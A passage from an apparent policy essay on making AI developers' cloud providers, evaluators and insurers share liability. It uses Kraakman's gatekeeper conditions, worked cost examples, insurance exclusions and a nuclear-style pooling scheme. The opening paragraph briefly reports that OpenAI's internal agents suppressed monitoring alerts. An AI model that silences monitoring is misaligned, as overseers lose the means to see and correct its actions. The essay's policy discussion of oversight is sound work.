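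The suit may also make developers less open. The evidence in it includes OpenAI's own reports that the company's internal agents had suppressed monitoring alerts and that more capable models are harder to supervise. If publishing such findings helps the state sue, a developer's lawyers will advise it to publish fewer. A law could reduce this effect by lowering penalties for problems that a company finds and reports promptly.

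California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. It did not sue the companies that supplied the computing.

### Making the gatekeeper liable

Gatekeeper liability would let the state or a victim sue a supplier or evaluator that could have stopped the developer. The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman worked out when this makes sense in *Gatekeepers* (1986). He had in mind people such as accountants and lawyers, whose clients can't complete certain transactions without them. He gave four conditions:

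- Practicable penalties on the wrongdoer don't deter serious misconduct.
- The gatekeeper's own interests don't give it enough reason to intervene.
- The gatekeeper can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever alternatives the market offers.
- Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost.

Frontier AI probably meets his condition on penalties for the worst disasters, because a developer that caused $200 billion of damage might not be able to pay for it. The fines for smaller breaches are also tiny. Cloud providers don't have enough reason of their own to intervene either, since none is known to have acted after the incidents of 2026.

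Kraakman's condition on prevention is harder to meet. A cloud provider can stop a training run while chips are scarce, but it has no power over a developer that owns its own chips. An evaluator can't stop anything unless the developer needs its approval. A law requiring a certificate before release would make evaluators gatekeepers, and it would be sensible to hold them responsible for the models they certify only if such a law existed.

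The cost of detection depends on the type of breach. Making a cloud provider liable for ignoring an illegally large training run would be reasonable, because the provider can estimate a run's size cheaply. Making it liable for a customer's skipped safety test would mostly punish bad luck, because the provider's records don't show whether the test was done. An evaluator with deep access could discover that the test was skipped, but could not find every hidden danger in a model.

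Making a provider fully liable could also lead it to suspend too many developers. Suppose the provider in the invented example had to pay for the whole harm from each breach, an average of $4 billion. Because a suspension costs it only $250 million, it would suspend a developer whenever it saw more than a 6% chance of a breach. But if the suspension costs the developer and its users another $2 billion, it is worthwhile overall only when the chance of a breach is above 56%. The provider would therefore have a financial reason to suspend many developers that had probably done nothing wrong.

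Banks have behaved rather like this. American law requires them to report suspicious transactions and penalizes them for missing too many, so they filed about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 financial year, according to the Treasury's financial crimes unit. Some banks have also closed the accounts of whole groups of customers, such as money-transfer businesses, because checking those customers cost more than their accounts brought in.

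Evaluators might leave the market even sooner. In the earlier example, an evaluator catches half of breaches, and those it misses carry a 0.3% yearly chance of a $200 billion incident, an expected loss of $600 million a year. If a law made the evaluator liable for 5% of the damage, it would expect to pay $30 million a year, more than the $24 million cost of a permanent team of 20. A small nonprofit would close or refuse the most dangerous assignments, where outside evaluation matters most.

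A legislature could avoid this by making gatekeepers liable only for breaches they know about, but gatekeepers would then do better not to look. Suppose the penalty for ignoring a known breach is high enough that the cloud provider suspends the developer whenever it finds one. If monitoring doesn't change the developer's behaviour, a provider that monitors expects to lose $87.5 million a year, including the $20 million cost of monitoring, while one that never looks expects to lose $60 million.

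The law could avoid this problem by requiring the provider to act on someone else's finding, as a contract could. A provider that received written notice of a serious breach from an approved evaluator couldn't claim ignorance. The law could also protect the provider from being sued by the developer for suspending service in good faith, as American law already protects banks that report suspicious transactions. Neither the Illinois act nor California's auditor laws give cloud providers this duty or protection.

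### Knowing the customer

The US government has proposed some duties for cloud providers, but for a different purpose. In January 2024 the Commerce Department published a draft rule that would require American providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do, and to report those who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not issued a final rule by January 2025, when the executive order behind the AI reporting requirement was revoked. An older order on identifying customers remained in force.

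The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company can rent the same chips through a cloud service abroad. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control this remote use as it controls exports. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate.

Both measures would make providers keep better records and give them a legal reason to refuse some business. But they cover only foreign customers, so they would put no safety condition on OpenAI or Anthropic. They might still make it cheaper to monitor those companies later, because a provider that had built a system to estimate and report foreign training runs could apply it to American customers at relatively little cost.

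### What an insurer gains from inspection

An insurer has a reason to monitor developers even without a legal duty, because it pays when something goes wrong. It can also penalize unsafe developers, at the cost of at most the premium, by raising the price or refusing cover, as Hartford Steam Boiler could with the boilers it insured.

Some companies already sell insurance for AI in this way. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Armilla assesses companies' AI products and arranges insurance, partly through the Lloyd's of London market, that pays if the products stop performing as tested. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched in 2025, combines a standard for AI agents with audits and insurance. These products mainly suit businesses that sell or use AI and could lose money from wrong answers, leaked data or agents that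 misbehave. Such losses happen often enough for an insurer to learn which precautions work.

Frontier developers have much less insurance than they might need. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would cover only 0.15% of the damage in the invented example.

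An insurer with $300 million at stake wouldn't pay for a thorough evaluation just to prevent a catastrophe. A $2 million evaluation that lowered the chance of a catastrophe by 0.3 percentage points would save the insurer $900,000 on average. The insurer would still gain from checking for smaller, more common problems, so it would probably look carefully at how a developer protects customers' data and much less carefully at whether the developer's model could help someone make a pathogen.

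An insurer doesn't have to pay for the evaluation itself. It could ask to see the unredacted report of an audit that Illinois had already made compulsory, and charge more if the report was bad or the auditor had a poor reputation. The developer would then have a financial reason to hire a strict auditor. But the saving on premiums would have to be large to matter, because a developer with Anthropic's rate of sales takes in $5 million in about an hour.

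### Losses that insurers won't cover

Many insurers have preferred to exclude AI from their policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims involving generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, has drafted a broader exclusion for almost any use of AI. An insurer does not have to pay the claims it excludes, so it has no reason to spend money inspecting how its customers use AI.

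Insurers are wary partly because a single AI model can cause many losses at once. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies of $10 million each, and each has a 1% chance of a claim in a given year. The insurer will pay $100 million a year on average. If the claims are independent, it will almost certainly pay less than $250 million in any one year. But if all 1,000 customers use the same model, and a flaw that causes one claim causes all of them, the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $10 billion. The average is still $100 million, but the insurer must have $10 billion available. If holding that money costs 8% a year, the insurer has to charge an extra $800 million, and few customers will pay nine times their expected losses.

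An insurer in that position would have a strong reason to inspect the model, since one inspection could protect it from all 1,000 claims. But its contracts are with the model's users, and the developer doesn't have to allow an inspection. The insurer could offer users a discount for choosing a model that an approved evaluator had examined. That might work better than inspecting each user, if enough developers wanted the insured users' business.

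Governments have sometimes made an industry insure itself against losses too large for any insurer to cover. Under the Price-Anderson Act, American nuclear operators buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than that, every operator has to contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total coverage to about $16 billion. Each operator could therefore lose money from an accident at another operator's plant.

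Suppose five frontier developers had to split equally the first $50 billion of damage caused by any one of them. Each would pay $10 billion after a disaster that large. If a breach had a 2% chance of causing one, each breach by a competitor would cost a developer $200 million on average. The cloud provider in the invented example has the same amount at stake, but unlike the cloud provider, a developer would lose no sales by reporting a competitor. It might even gain some, so the others would need protection against false accusations. No developer would let a competitor read its training records, so the five would have to pay an evaluator to read them.
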